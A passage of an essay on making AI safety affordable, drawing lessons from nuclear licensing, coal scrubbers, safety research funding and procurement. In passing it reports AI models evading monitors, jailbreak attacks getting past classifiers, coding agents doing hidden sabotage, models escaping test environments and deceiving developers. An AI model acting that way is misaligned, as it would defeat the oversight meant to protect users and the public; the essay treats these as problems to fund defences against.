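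The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, supports their concern about independence. It found that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's oversight, in part because the White House must now approve changes to the agency's rules. Nieh rejects this and says the NRC still makes its own decisions. Staffing may be a more immediate problem. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more NRC jobs, and that one of the agency's commissioners warned it had already lost some of its most experienced people. With fewer experts, the NRC could become both slower and less careful.

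Faster licensing should shorten companies' waits, but it does little about missing tools, badly scheduled crews or slow concrete work. If Eash-Gates and colleagues are right about where the money went, construction could stay expensive even after the NRC finishes its overhaul.

### Accidents and lost trust

Countries have also abandoned nuclear power for political reasons that had little to do with cost. Italy voted against it in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new plants, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima meltdowns in Japan. Germany decided to close its remaining reactors the same year.

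The reaction to Fukushima was large compared with the direct harm from radiation. Japan's government has confirmed one death from the radiation. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures saved about $0.2 billion a year by avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents.

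People who breathe the smoke from coal plants therefore suffer much of the harm from giving up nuclear power. AI Impacts uses estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, natural gas 3 and nuclear power 0.03. If nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, about 20,000 fewer people would die each year. If it replaced gas instead, about 2,000 fewer would die, which is a more realistic figure now that the United States burns much less coal.

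The effects of accidents and expensive rules on nuclear costs are hard to separate. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required more documentation, and productivity at nuclear sites fell sharply. But American costs were already rising before then, so the accident can't account for the whole increase. An industry that wants to avoid expensive rules has a strong reason to prevent the accidents that lead to them.

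### What differs for AI

Developers train a frontier AI model in weeks or months, much less time than it takes to build a reactor, so regulators can often apply a new rule to the next model instead. Developers can also add some safeguards to a finished model, such as classifiers that screen conversations. Changing rules midway is riskiest for measures that affect pretraining, such as filtering the training data. If a new rule forced a company to discard a three-month run on 100,000 chips, the lost computing would be worth about $650 million at $3 per chip-hour. Regulators could avoid most of these losses by announcing such rules before a run starts.

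AI models are also cheap to copy. Each reactor needs its own concrete, crews and inspectors, but an AI company can test one model and spread the cost over billions of answers. Rules are therefore less likely to price out large AI developers, whose costs of complying with AI laws are so far tiny compared with their revenue. A small developer has fewer customers to spread the cost over and could still find the same tests unaffordable.

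Accidents are worse when models are easy to copy, because every copy has the same flaws. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, no government can shut down every copy the way Germany shut down its reactors. If a disaster turned the public against AI, new restrictions might stop careful companies from selling it while copies of the dangerous model stayed in use.

AI may also be harder for the public to reject. Voters could give up nuclear power without noticing much difference at home, because gas plants supply the same electricity, whereas people who use chatbots every day would notice losing them. That might protect the AI industry after a minor accident, but it could also delay a response to a serious danger.

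The lack of an agreed measure of risk is a bigger problem for AI rules. Nuclear regulators can measure a dose in millirem and estimate the chance of a meltdown. Guerra and Khlaaf describe how the NRC's first major estimate, in 1975, overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and how the NRC moved away from it in 1979. Regulators around the world later used its general approach. Even with these tools, people disagree about how much protection against small doses is worth paying for.

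An AI law that required risk to be "as low as reasonably achievable" would be much harder to apply. Nobody can say how many deaths another month of testing would prevent, so a regulator might instead base its requirements on what a company can afford, as Devanney claims nuclear regulators do. OpenAI, with annual revenue reported near $70 billion, could then have to spend a great deal. It would also have less reason to invest in making safeguards cheaper if the regulator responded only by demanding more of them.

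A fixed limit would avoid this, but only if regulators knew what to limit. California's SB 53 instead leaves most of the choice of safeguards to developers. This makes a rise in costs like nuclear power's unlikely, but it also means relying on companies to decide how much safety is enough.

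## How pollution controls on coal plants became cheaper

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the eyes, nose and throat and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes most of this gas from a power plant's exhaust. It adds to the cost of electricity without generating any, so it is more like an AI safeguard than a solar panel is. Even so, the cost of building one fell by about half in the twenty years after American law created a market for scrubbers.

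In the most common design, the exhaust passes through a mixture of limestone and water. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004), in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies*, give the overall reaction as

SO₂ + CaCO₃ + ½O₂ + 2H₂O → CO₂ + CaSO₄·2H₂O

In a scrubber, sulphur dioxide (SO₂) combines with limestone to form gypsum. The plant can bury the gypsum as waste or sell it, for example to makers of plasterboard, but gypsum is worth far less than a scrubber costs. The main benefit is cleaner air for the people who live downwind. A power company therefore has little reason to install a scrubber unless the law requires or rewards it.

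### Patents before and after the rules

London power stations used scrubbers before the Second World War, and the US government began paying for research on sulphur controls in the 1950s. Yet American power plants had only three commercial scrubbers in 1971. Several laws and regulations then changed the market:

| Year | Main change | What it meant for scrubbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–71 | National air-quality standards and emission limits for new plants | Plants could install a scrubber or burn low-sulphur coal |
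| 1979 | New plants had to remove 70–90% of their sulphur dioxide | Every new coal plant effectively needed a scrubber |
| 1990 | A national cap with tradable permits | Existing plants could install a scrubber, change their coal or buy permits |

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, counted American patents on sulphur control. Inventors filed no more than four a year before 1970 and at least 76 a year afterwards. The number of companies selling scrubbers in the United States grew from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

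The team also tested whether patents followed regulation or public research spending. The timing of regulation explained 64% of the variation in a carefully selected set of patents and 39% in a broader one. Research spending explained only 4% in the broader set. The 64% figure is probably too high, because the researchers had to decide when each rule began and stopped affecting inventors, which makes a good fit easier to find. Patent counts also leave out some of what research contributes. In 1972 the government paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power plant, and Taylor and colleagues call that facility key to the designs now used around the world.

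Strict rules also changed what people tried to invent. Washing coal before burning it removes less than 30% of the sulphur, so washing alone could not meet the 1979 standard. Patents for coal washing fell steeply, and researchers turned to technologies that could remove more. Even the prospect of a rule encouraged patenting, which peaked again in 1988, when Congress was considering the tighter limits it passed in 1990.

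The 1979 standard applied only to new plants and those that underwent major changes, so power companies could avoid it by keeping their old plants running. They bought fewer scrubbers than expected, and in 2004 only about 30% of American coal capacity had scrubbers.

### Why costs rose before they fell

Early estimates of scrubber costs were much too low. *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models* (Yeh and Rubin, 2011) reports that costs rose up to fivefold as engineers redesigned the first systems to work reliably. Developers had assumed that cheap materials would survive inside a scrubber and that problems such as corrosion would be easy to solve. In practice, minerals built up until crews had to clear them with shovels, jackhammers or even dynamite. Costs did not begin to fall until the 1980s.

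Early cost increases are common. *Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2007) covers seven industrial technologies, including scrubbers. Costs rose at first for all four with early data, mainly because the first designs performed poorly. The fuller report behind that study, *Estimating the Future Trends in the Cost of CO2 Capture Technologies* (IEAGHG, 2006), warns that research on experience curves often leaves out such increases.

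The later decline was steady but slower than for solar panels. Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, estimated the cost of fitting the same scrubber to the same 500-megawatt plant in different years. The cost was $254 per kilowatt in 1976, or $127 million for the plant (in 1997 dollars), and then fell by 11% with each doubling of the world's scrubber capacity. At that rate, halving the cost takes about six doublings, compared with about three for solar panels.

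The estimate is based on only a few cost studies and depends heavily on the starting date. A cost that rises fivefold and then halves is still two and a half times the first cost estimate. That comparison makes the later pollution controls look slightly worse than they were, because the early ones often did not work.

The 11% figure also leaves out improvements in performance, because it is calculated as if every scrubber removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide. The best systems removed 95% by 1989 and now remove 98–99%. Going from 90% to 98% removal cuts a plant's sulphur dioxide emissions by four-fifths.

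Scrubbers also became cheaper to run. Taylor and colleagues examined 88 American plants with at least twelve years of experience and found that operating costs fell by 17% each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled. One reason was that power companies hired chemical engineers or trained specialists to run the scrubbers instead of leaving them to the boiler crews. Learning by doing seems to have mattered more for scrubbers than in solar factories, where Kavlak and colleagues credited it with only 7% of the fall in panel costs.

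### The sulphur trading programme

The 1990 law capped the total sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit and gave them permits, each allowing one ton of emissions. A plant that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits. If removing a ton costs $100 at one plant and $400 at another, the first plant can remove an extra ton and sell its permit to the second for $200. The first plant gains $100 and the second saves $200.

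Permits were much cheaper than expected. Forecasts made around 1990 ranged from roughly $300 to more than $1,000 a ton. At the government's annual auctions, the lowest successful bid was $131 in 1993 and $66 in 1996.

Better scrubbers explain only a small part of the difference. After Congress deregulated the railways in 1980, freight rates fell, and power plants in the Midwest could buy low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana more cheaply. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) estimates that, at plants without scrubbers, changes in coal prices lowered the cost of removing one more ton of sulphur dioxide by about $200 between 1985 and 1995, while technical improvements lowered it by about $50. The $50 saving came largely from learning to burn low-sulphur coal in existing boilers.

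Permit prices later became a poor guide to the cost of cutting pollution. They reached $860 at the 2006 auction, when power companies expected stricter limits, and fell below $1 in 2012 because of new rules.

Taylor and colleagues doubt that trading encouraged more innovation than ordinary rules. Most of the improvement in scrubbers came before 1990, and the new law then shrank the market for them. Power companies typically switched to low-sulphur coal at many plants and installed scrubbers at a few. This met the cap cheaply, but it ended hopes of a large market for dry scrubbers, which cost less than other scrubbers but remove less sulphur.

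Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, found evidence in favour of trading. Patents from the 1990s helped scrubbers remove more sulphur. Earlier patents made scrubbers cheaper to run, but he found little evidence that they improved removal. This may be because the trading programme let a plant sell a permit for every extra ton it removed, while a plant that simply had to remove 90% gained nothing from removing 95%. Popp's results do not directly contradict Taylor's, because Popp estimated the effect of patents from data on operating plants, while Taylor's removal figures describe what engineers designed new scrubbers to achieve.

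### How accurate forecasts of regulatory costs are

Rubin, Yeh and colleagues concluded from the history of scrubbers that forecasts that ignore innovation are likely to overestimate the cost of new pollution rules. They limited this conclusion to technologies that companies already sell but few customers use. In the early 1970s, when scrubbers barely worked, the cost forecasts were too low.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later estimates of the costs of 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. Forecasts of unit cost, such as the cost of removing one ton of pollution, were much better. For ordinary federal rules, they were often accurate, and they were too high about as often as too low. Regulators consistently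 overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, and unexpected innovation was an important reason.

Regulators often overestimated total costs because they misjudged how much a rule would change what factories did. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $1 million each on filters, but 20 already have them and another 20 ignore the rule. The total is $60 million instead of $100 million, even though each filter costs what the regulator predicted. The rule also cuts pollution less than the regulator expected, so its benefits are smaller.

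Later work was less favourable to regulation. In *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), the White House budget office reviewed 47 rules and concluded that agencies tend to overestimate benefits as well as costs. Harrington extended the sample in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) and found that agencies overestimated both, with no clear bias in the ratio of benefits to costs. None of these samples is random, because researchers can include only rules that somebody studied again after they took effect.

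Forecasts for AI laws could be wrong in the same way. The disagreement over the EU AI Act was mostly about how many systems it would cover and which requirements firms already met, and much less about the cost of each requirement.

### What carries over to AI

The history of scrubbers is good evidence that a mandate can lower the cost of a safeguard that buyers would not otherwise want. Inventors and suppliers responded once they could expect customers, and operators learned from running the scrubbers. A mandate is not always necessary, since Anthropic made its classifiers far cheaper without one. Mandates are more useful when the harms fall mainly on outsiders, because developers then have less reason to buy safeguards themselves.

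A country can also benefit from rules that other countries adopt first. Japan in the 1970s and Germany in the 1980s required coal plants to cut nitrogen oxides, another group of pollutants, using catalytic equipment. American coal plants did not install such equipment until 1993. By then, engineers had learned from foreign plants that American ones could use cheaper designs than originally planned. AI developers could learn from each other faster if they shared their methods, because copying software is easier than building equipment.

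However, a sulphur rule is much easier to enforce than an AI safety rule. The 1990 law required plants to measure their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously at the chimney, so regulators could count the tons, and a company could not meet its limit with a scrubber that removed very little. No comparable instrument exists for AI safety, so a mandate might create a market for the cheapest safeguard that passes an inspection, even if it does little.

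A scrubber that removes 95% of a coal plant's sulphur this year will remove about 95% next year if the crew maintains it, because sulphur does not adapt to the scrubber. AI developers, by contrast, have to keep paying for new defences, because people who attack models change their methods when one fails, and a capable model might learn to avoid a monitor.

The share that gets past the controls also matters more for AI than for coal plants. If 5% of a plant's sulphur dioxide escapes, it does roughly 5% of the damage that all of it would have done. In Anthropic's test of its first classifiers, 4.4% of machine-written attacks succeeded. If each new attack had that chance independently, someone who tried 50 would have an almost 90% chance of getting at least one through.

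## Public research and purchasing to make safe AI cheaper

Governments can try to lower the cost of safe AI by funding research or by promising to buy from companies that build it. How much they should spend depends on how much reducing the risk is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) concludes that under most of the assumptions he tried, the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP a year on reducing the danger that AI kills everyone. Foundations and donors around the world expect to spend less than a hundredth of that amount in 2026.

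### What a smaller risk is worth

American agencies that write safety rules need a dollar value for a small cut in the risk of death. Platypus Economics, a newsletter, explains the calculation with an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, and economists call that amount the value of a statistical life. Airbags cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 people, or $1.2 million per life, so by this measure they are worth far more than they cost.

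Jones applies the same price to a risk that everyone shares. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the about $85,000 the economy produces per American in a year. He also points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

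A large risk justifies spending only if the money reduces it. Jones's quick version of the calculation is

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses a cautious 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 for the value of life, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8%.

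His full model adds diminishing returns. In slightly rearranged form, it is

remaining risk = R × [(1 − m) + m × (1 − e)^(T × s)]

where R is the risk if nobody spends anything, m is the share of it that money could remove, e is the fraction of that removable part that one whole year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and s is the share of GDP spent each year. In the baseline, R is 1%, m and e are both one half, and T is ten years.

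Spending 10% of GDP for ten years adds up to one year's GDP. That halves the removable part and brings the risk down from 1% to 0.75%. Doubling the spending halves the removable part again, but this time the risk falls only to 0.625%. Society should keep adding money until the last dollar saves a dollar's worth of life, after allowing for the consumption people give up. In the baseline that happens at 15.8% of GDP, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

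| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

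It makes sense to spend less on AI safety when the spending achieves little, but also when it is so effective that a small sum achieves most of what is needed. Research that makes safety cheaper could therefore raise the right budget at first and lower it later.

The right budget can also be zero. The first dollar spent brings less than a dollar of benefit if spending a year's GDP would eliminate only 10% of the removable risk, or if the risk is only 0.1% to begin with. Under Jones's equations, with the other baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 0.24%. He also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The right budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations but was zero in a third of them.

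The weakest number in the model is e, because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. Jones doesn't know its value, so he lets it vary from zero to 99%. The model also has no limit on how fast a field can absorb money. Recommended spending in the baseline is nearly $5 trillion a year, and there are far too few researchers to spend it well.

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, questioned the figure of $10 million per life because some charities save lives for far less. This is a good point for a donor choosing between causes, but it matters less for a government that already uses $10 million in road safety decisions. Jones has taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, which could benefit from public money for safety research, but Platypus Economics notes that he wrote the paper before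 the move.

### What funders spend now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025, about $570 million in total, and what they expect to give in 2026, about $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied 72% of the 2025 money, so the field depends heavily on one foundation and the couple who mainly fund it.

The 2026 total is uncertain. It includes $1 billion from Coefficient that covers catastrophic risks in general, and it counts some grants twice because one funder passes money to another. It also includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. By November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. But the total leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams and most of what governments spend.

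In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times the 2026 total. If companies and governments together spent five times as much as the philanthropists, 1% of GDP would still be about 28 times the combined spending. The "3 OOMs" in the forum post's title (three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand) is also defensible, since Jones's average of 8.1% of GDP is more than 4,000 times the 2025 total. By any of these comparisons, actual spending is far below the model's figure, except in the third of cases where that figure is zero.

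### Why companies underfund shared research

Suppose a safety technique costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five AI companies $40 million. The industry as a whole would gain a net $100 million, but a company that paid for the research alone would lose $60 million. If rivals can copy the result, each company does better by waiting for another to pay. Keeping the technique secret wouldn't reduce the developer's loss, and the other four would have to do without it or pay to invent it again.

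The example leaves out any accidents the technique would prevent outside the industry, and counting them would strengthen the case for public money. Jones told Gilson that the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, as in the race models described earlier.

Public funding can solve the copying problem because it can pay for research that is meant to be copied. Once researchers publish a method, another company can use it by reading the paper and adapting the code. RLHF spread this way. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, when it was already standard practice in machine learning. Publication is less useful when a method needs skills or data that only a few companies have, and it can also show attackers how a safeguard works.

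Companies publish some safety research without subsidies, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Publishing can help them recruit staff, reassure customers and influence regulators. Those rewards favour work that produces a visible result fairly soon, so the shortage of safety research is probably worst in basic research with no foreseeable product. DARPA, the American military's research agency, argues in *AI Forge* (2026) that industry neglects important security problems that lack immediate commercial uses.

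### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

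The projects range well beyond computer science. Economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and information shape people's behaviour are applying the same mathematics to AI systems, including to decide what a system should remember or forget. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

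These grants are too recent to show whether they will make safe AI cheaper, but the number of applications gives some indication of how much more money the field could use. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at the same average would have cost roughly £18 million. Even if all of them deserved funding, this is evidence for a near-term budget of tens of millions for such a programme. Spending Jones's hundreds of billions would require a much larger field.

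Regular funding would help draw researchers into AI safety, since a physicist is more likely to change subject if there will be another grant in two years. UK AISI's programme has been less steady. In February the institute said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August, *The Alignment Project* called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

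OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, slightly less than one hour's revenue at an annual rate near $70 billion. In October, the chip maker Nvidia committed computing it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund.

### ARIA's change of course

A second British programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million and a narrower aim. ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, wants software that comes with a mathematical proof that it does what its designers specified. The proof covers every possible input, not just those tried in a test. A small trusted program called a kernel checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote it.

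ARIA planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for this work, under a contract that DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed at £18 million. ARIA cancelled it in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities by default.

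ARIA then cancelled a planned round of funding for uses such as energy grids and supply chains, and moved the programme towards cybersecurity. Existing projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the main product will be a free toolkit that groups of AI agents can use to write software and prove it correct. In 2026 the agency also invited some teams to build security-critical components using such methods and other teams to attack those components.

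The cancellation probably saved most of £18 million, and an agency's ability to stop a project its director no longer believes in is a strength. It also shows that public research on AI is hard to plan, because governments often take a year or two to design a programme and choose teams. By then, companies may have built what the programme was meant to produce for other reasons, or made the original problem irrelevant.

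### AI Forge in the United States

The American programme, AI Forge, revises its questions every six months to try to deal with this. DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced it in June 2026, working with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme covers understanding why a model behaves as it does, keeping control of it, and making it withstand deliberate attack. DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) says the aim is to reduce the risk of this research so that frontier companies will invest in it themselves.

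Only American universities and military academies can apply, and each may submit one proposal per cycle. *About AI Forge*, a page run by GovSignals, the contractor that operates the programme's website, lists a cap of $1.5 million per project in the first cycle, with cloud computing paid for separately. Projects last 12 months, and researchers should release their results under a licence that lets anyone use them, including companies. That would help make the results cheap for everyone.

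In late August the site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. Proposals for the second cycle were due in early November. DARPA's announcement gives no total budget, but a rough estimate based on the cap is that twenty projects per cycle and two cycles a year would cost at most $60 million a year, excluding computing costs. That maximum would be more than Britain's Alignment Project has awarded in total, and about a quarter of the highest estimate given earlier for one two-week pause at OpenAI.

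### Research done by AI systems

Safety research could also become cheaper if AI systems did more of it. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* recommends using AI agents on a large scale to work on alignment problems, and argues that this would be worthwhile even if only about 1% of their output were useful.

That depends on what it costs to find the useful 1%. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results at $20 each, and ten are good. The computing costs $2,000 per good result, which is very cheap. But if a researcher paid $100 an hour needs two hours to check each result, checking adds $200,000, bringing the total to $22,000 per good result. More than 90% of the money goes to checking, so cheaper agents would hardly change the total.

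Automated research therefore helps most where checking is also automatic. ARIA's kernel is the clearest case, because it can reject a thousand faulty proofs at almost no cost. Dalrymple also thinks a proof checker would be much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests. But a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. It is easy to state precisely that a firewall blocks every connection not on a list, but nobody has an equally precise statement of "this model will not deceive its developers". People would still have to judge research on that problem, including research written by any model that was trying to mislead them.

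ARIA expects AI companies to use the toolkit to train their next models in formal reasoning, which Dalrymple calls a "win-win". This training would make the models better at proving software safe. It would also improve their mathematics and programming generally, at public expense.

### Credits, contracts and reserved computing

AE Studio wants governments to create demand for safe AI as they did for solar power, by rewarding companies that adopt good methods and not punishing those that don't. It suggests computing credits or grants, preference in government contracts, and a requirement that data centres on federal land or with federal funding set aside part of their computing for alignment research.

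Computing credits are the easiest form of support to hand out, but they are also the easiest to waste because they can replace money a company would have spent anyway. A company might already plan to spend $50 million on computing for safety research. If the government gives it $50 million in credits for that research, the company can use its own money to train a more capable model. Taxpayers would then have funded capabilities without increasing safety research. The government could pay only for increases over the previous year, but that would favour companies that had done very little before.

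A contract gives the government more control, because it is the customer and can test what it buys. For example, an agency might treat a bid from a company with strong safeguards as 10% lower than it is. A safe system at $105 million would then count as $94.5 million and beat a less safe one at $100 million. The public pays $5 million extra, and other customers benefit only if the company uses the same safeguards for everyone instead of building a special version for the government. The preference would have less influence on large companies, since a $1 billion contract is only about 1.4% of OpenAI's reported annual revenue. It would matter more to a smaller company trying to win its first large customer.

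Reserving computing power for researchers could be worth more than any of the current research programmes. Setting aside 5% of a data centre with 100,000 chips would provide 5,000 chips, worth about $130 million a year at $3 per chip-hour. University researchers, who rarely have access to that much computing power, could test ideas on much larger models.

AE Studio, however, would reserve the computing for "capability-friendly" alignment research. This makes the rule more acceptable to companies and politicians, but it subsidizes work that companies already have a reason to pay for.

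### Keeping capability work out of safety budgets

Research supports the concern of the reader who asked AE Studio whether a government could tell safety work from capability work. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, combined each model's results on general tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed it. On several popular safety tests, including one of truthfulness, models did better largely because they were more capable overall. A company could therefore report progress on safety by training a bigger model. On some other tests, more capable models did worse because they had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

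The study's remedy was to prefer safety measures that capability alone does not improve. A funder could apply the idea by subtracting the expected gain:

credited safety gain = measured gain − gain expected from higher capability

If a model's safety score rises by 12 points, and models that improved as much in general ability typically gained 8, the funder credits the method with 4. This would give little credit to a method that makes models safer by making them more capable, which is the kind AE Studio hopes for. That seems right for a subsidy, because companies should be willing to buy such a method without one. The calculation needs many comparable models, and companies could still learn to do well on whichever safety tests the funder chose.

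Newer programmes rely more on rules about who chooses the research questions and who sees the results. AI Forge has officials and companies agree on 15 research challenges before universities apply, and a council of government sponsors picks the teams and watches them demonstrate their results. These rules make it harder to relabel an existing project as safety research. But the companies helped write the challenges, and research on making a model reliable under attack is valuable to anyone selling one, so it is still unclear how much of the benefit is safety.

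Funders can also pay for work that has no use except safety. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund that mostly supports work against extinction risks, has offered a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between rival AI laboratories. The inspectors would look for dangers such as models escaping from test environments. Inspections do little to make models more capable, so companies would have little chance to relabel capabilities work as safety work. However, companies could stage an easy inspection to win the money, so the choice of independent supervisors is important.

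### Promising to buy in advance

An advance purchase commitment works like a prize paid out over many sales. A buyer promises to pay a set price for a certain quantity of a product if it meets a published standard. The buyer makes this promise before the product exists or before anyone has built enough of it. Companies take the risk of developing it, and the buyer pays nothing if they fail.

The best-known example is a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers had little reason to build factories to make the vaccine for children in poor countries, whose governments could not pay much. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion. Manufacturers that joined agreed to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return received about $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply. The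 economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

Not all of that was due to the commitment, since donors might have bought vaccines in some other way. The leading vaccines were also already far along in development when the donors made their promise, so the example is better evidence that a commitment can get factories built than that it can lead to an invention.

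For AI, a government might promise $200 million for software that detects at least 95% of hidden sabotage by coding agents, wrongly flags no more than one harmless task in 1,000, and adds less than 2% to computing costs. A laboratory independent of the sellers would run the tests. The offer would directly reward a cheap safeguard, whether the winner had described its earlier research as safety or capability work. Because software costs almost nothing to copy, the government could pay once for the right to give it to everybody, whereas the vaccine's buyers had to pay for every dose.

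Writing the standard is the difficult part. Doctors could test a vaccine by measuring antibodies and then counting cases of disease, but a test of sabotage detection needs examples of sabotage, and researchers would have to invent most of them. A product could pass by recognising the invented examples and still miss sabotage by a more capable model. The buyer could keep the examples secret, replace them regularly and hold back part of the payment until the product had worked for a year. However, a year without detected sabotage might only mean that the software had missed it.

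Commitments therefore suit products whose performance a buyer can check, such as Dalrymple's proposed firewall with a proof of correctness, or a classifier that blocks known kinds of requests about weapons. Grants work better for problems that nobody can yet state precisely, even though the funder pays whether or not the research succeeds.

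## Standards, audits and liability to make safe AI competitive

Private customers also have reasons to buy safe AI. A hospital or a travel agency loses money when its software gives false or harmful answers, so it may pay more for a system that makes fewer mistakes. Standards, audits, liability and insurance can strengthen that motive and also give developers a reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers.

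### What buyers reward without help

Some safety work pays for itself within a year. Writers on AI safety call a project an "alignment windfall" if a company expects it both to help make more powerful AI safe and to raise profits within 3–12 months, which makes it a short-term case of the negative safety tax. One example is Elicit, an AI research assistant that splits a literature review into small steps that people can check. Its users stake their reputations on the results, so making the system easier to oversee also helps sell it.

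Investors can punish visible failures quickly. Alphabet briefly lost about $100 billion in market value in 2023 after an advertisement for its chatbot contained a factual error, though competition from Microsoft probably worried investors too. Developers now advertise their models' good behaviour. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model. In one of the company's tests of computer use, Astra misbehaved 3.4% of the time, against 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

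Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor than Sol's. A customer notices when an agent ignores instructions, but has little reason to pay extra for reasoning that OpenAI's safety staff can read. Buyers therefore reward some kinds of safety much more than others.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that customers will care more about safety as AI agents take on more important work, but he doubts that markets will adapt fast enough. Airlines have a strong commercial reason to avoid crashes, and regulators pushed them too, yet deaths per kilometre flown took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, or about 9% a year.

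A method can stay in use for decades after its weaknesses are known. Barak gives the example of MD5, which computers use to check whether a file has changed. Researchers knew of its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, and it raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares. Its success is weak evidence that safety helps a company sell its products, because Anthropic also makes some of the most capable models, and a customer who chooses Claude to write software may not care about the company's safety policies. OpenAI has also grown very large.

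To isolate the effect of safety, a researcher would have to compare the sales of equally capable models that differ in safety, because company-wide revenue reflects both capability and safety. Anthropic has thrived while paying for its present safeguards, but it might not if they were much more expensive. Its success also doesn't prevent a less careful rival from causing an accident.

### Who pays for accidents

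Tsoy's model helps explain how much safety a market will produce. In the model, an AI provider serves client firms, which bear the cost of accidents. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each client. The clients then choose how much training to do themselves and compete for customers.

Each client chooses its own training to make this total as small as possible:

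accident losses + training cost = L / (k + n^ρ)^β + λk

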